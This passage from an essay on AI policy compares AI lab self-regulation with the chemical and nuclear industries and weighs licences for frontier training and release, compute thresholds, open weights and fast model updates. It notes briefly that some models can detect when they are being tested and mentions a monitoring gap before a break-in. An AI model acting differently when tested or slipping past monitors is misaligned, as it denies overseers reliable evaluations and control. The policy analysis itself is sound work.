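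Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to improve their reputations without changing much.

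The results on accidents were better. *Testing the Effects of Self-regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, whereas routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so self-regulation may work better when a failure also hurts the company.

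By that reasoning, AI labs might police themselves better on risks to their own customers than on risks to strangers. Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord has no automatic penalties, but it does provide for outside auditors.

Competition would make it harder for an AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety institute, to get companies to share safety lessons. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by sharing safety lessons with each other. AI labs compete for the same customers and may not want rivals to see how their models work. A public body could help by running the inspections itself and passing on the safety lessons without the trade secrets. The AI institute would also need a regulator it could call when a lab ignored it. Europe has one, but the US center can't order labs to make changes.

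### Licences for training and release

A licence would reverse the usual burden of proof. A lab would have to show that its plans were safe enough before going ahead, rather than the regulator having to prove that they were dangerous.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could regulate very large training runs in stages. Labs would first notify officials of these runs. Later they would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run, much as regulators approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

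A second approval would come before release. If independent tests didn't show that the model and its safeguards were safe enough, the regulator could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. Belfield suggests that governments make labs comply by letting only licensed developers accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training needs. Being denied chips would be a stronger threat than most fines, since a lab can't build its next model without them.

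Critics object that licences protect large companies. A lab with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and get through months of paperwork, while a start-up may not be able to. Belfield answers that the rules would apply only above a high threshold of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, which few companies can reach. The regulator would raise the threshold over time so that the rules kept covering only a few models.

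That answer protects small companies but makes the licence less reliable. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a start-up could build an equally dangerous model without a licence. The regulator would have to choose between covering more companies and missing some dangerous models. A better rule might use compute to decide who must run a quick test, and the result of that test to decide who needs a full licence. Governments could also subsidise small applicants, as the FDA does by waiving some fees for a small company's first drug.

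Large companies could still gain from licensing if they helped write the tests, because they might favour methods that only they could afford. Publishing draft standards and letting smaller developers challenge them would be a good response. The risk is a weak argument against licensing itself, because the market is already concentrated, mainly due to the high cost of training.

Another objection is that foreign rivals will catch up while domestic labs wait. A lab would lose less of its technical lead under a release licence, or under a joint delay of launches, than under a training licence. In either case, the rule could cover every model sold in the country, as the FDA's rules cover imported drugs. Foreign labs would then have no advantage in that market, though they could sell sooner elsewhere.

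Open-weight models are the hardest case for a national licence, because a government can stop a company from selling a foreign model but can't stop everyone from downloading it. Belfield proposes an international agreement that would give advanced chips only to countries that enforce similar rules. Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading labs despite American chip controls, so such an agreement might slow them without stopping dangerous abilities from spreading. A national licence would be most useful for reducing accidents at domestic labs, which it could do regardless of what foreign developers did.

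### A product that changes every month

Critics have a stronger case when they say that licences can't keep pace with AI. Labs now release new versions much more often than the once or twice a year that Belfield expected for frontier training runs, and each version can behave differently from the last. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within three weeks in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. If each version needed a ten-month review, the FDA's standard, it would be obsolete before it went on sale.

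Exempting updates would be quicker but risky. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and Boeing introduced the software involved in the crashes as part of a change to an approved design. An AI lab under commercial pressure would also have a reason to describe a major change as minor.

American medical-device law offers a possible compromise. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for certain future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for each one. An AI lab could similarly get advance approval to tighten filters or fix specific bugs. It would still need a new review if it trained the model further, gave it new tools or weakened a safeguard. Random checks by the regulator would discourage the lab from mislabelling changes.

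The lack of settled tests is harder to solve. American aircraft rules require any failure that could destroy a large passenger plane to be extremely improbable, usually read as less than one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that risk from the known failure rates of each part. Drug reviewers can compare groups of patients in a controlled trial. Nobody yet has a comparable way to measure the chance that an AI model will help with a catastrophe, and some models can detect when they are being tested. No frontier model could pass if a regulator required proof to the aviation standard, but a licence based on whatever the labs could prove would give little assurance of safety.

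A regulator can judge some precautions without measuring a model's overall danger. It could check whether a training system can reach the internet, whether monitors cover every agent that uses tools, and how quickly staff can stop a run. An inspector checking these points could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the July break-in. A first licence could therefore cover containment during training and testing. A separate licence for release could follow once testers agree on what tests a model must pass.
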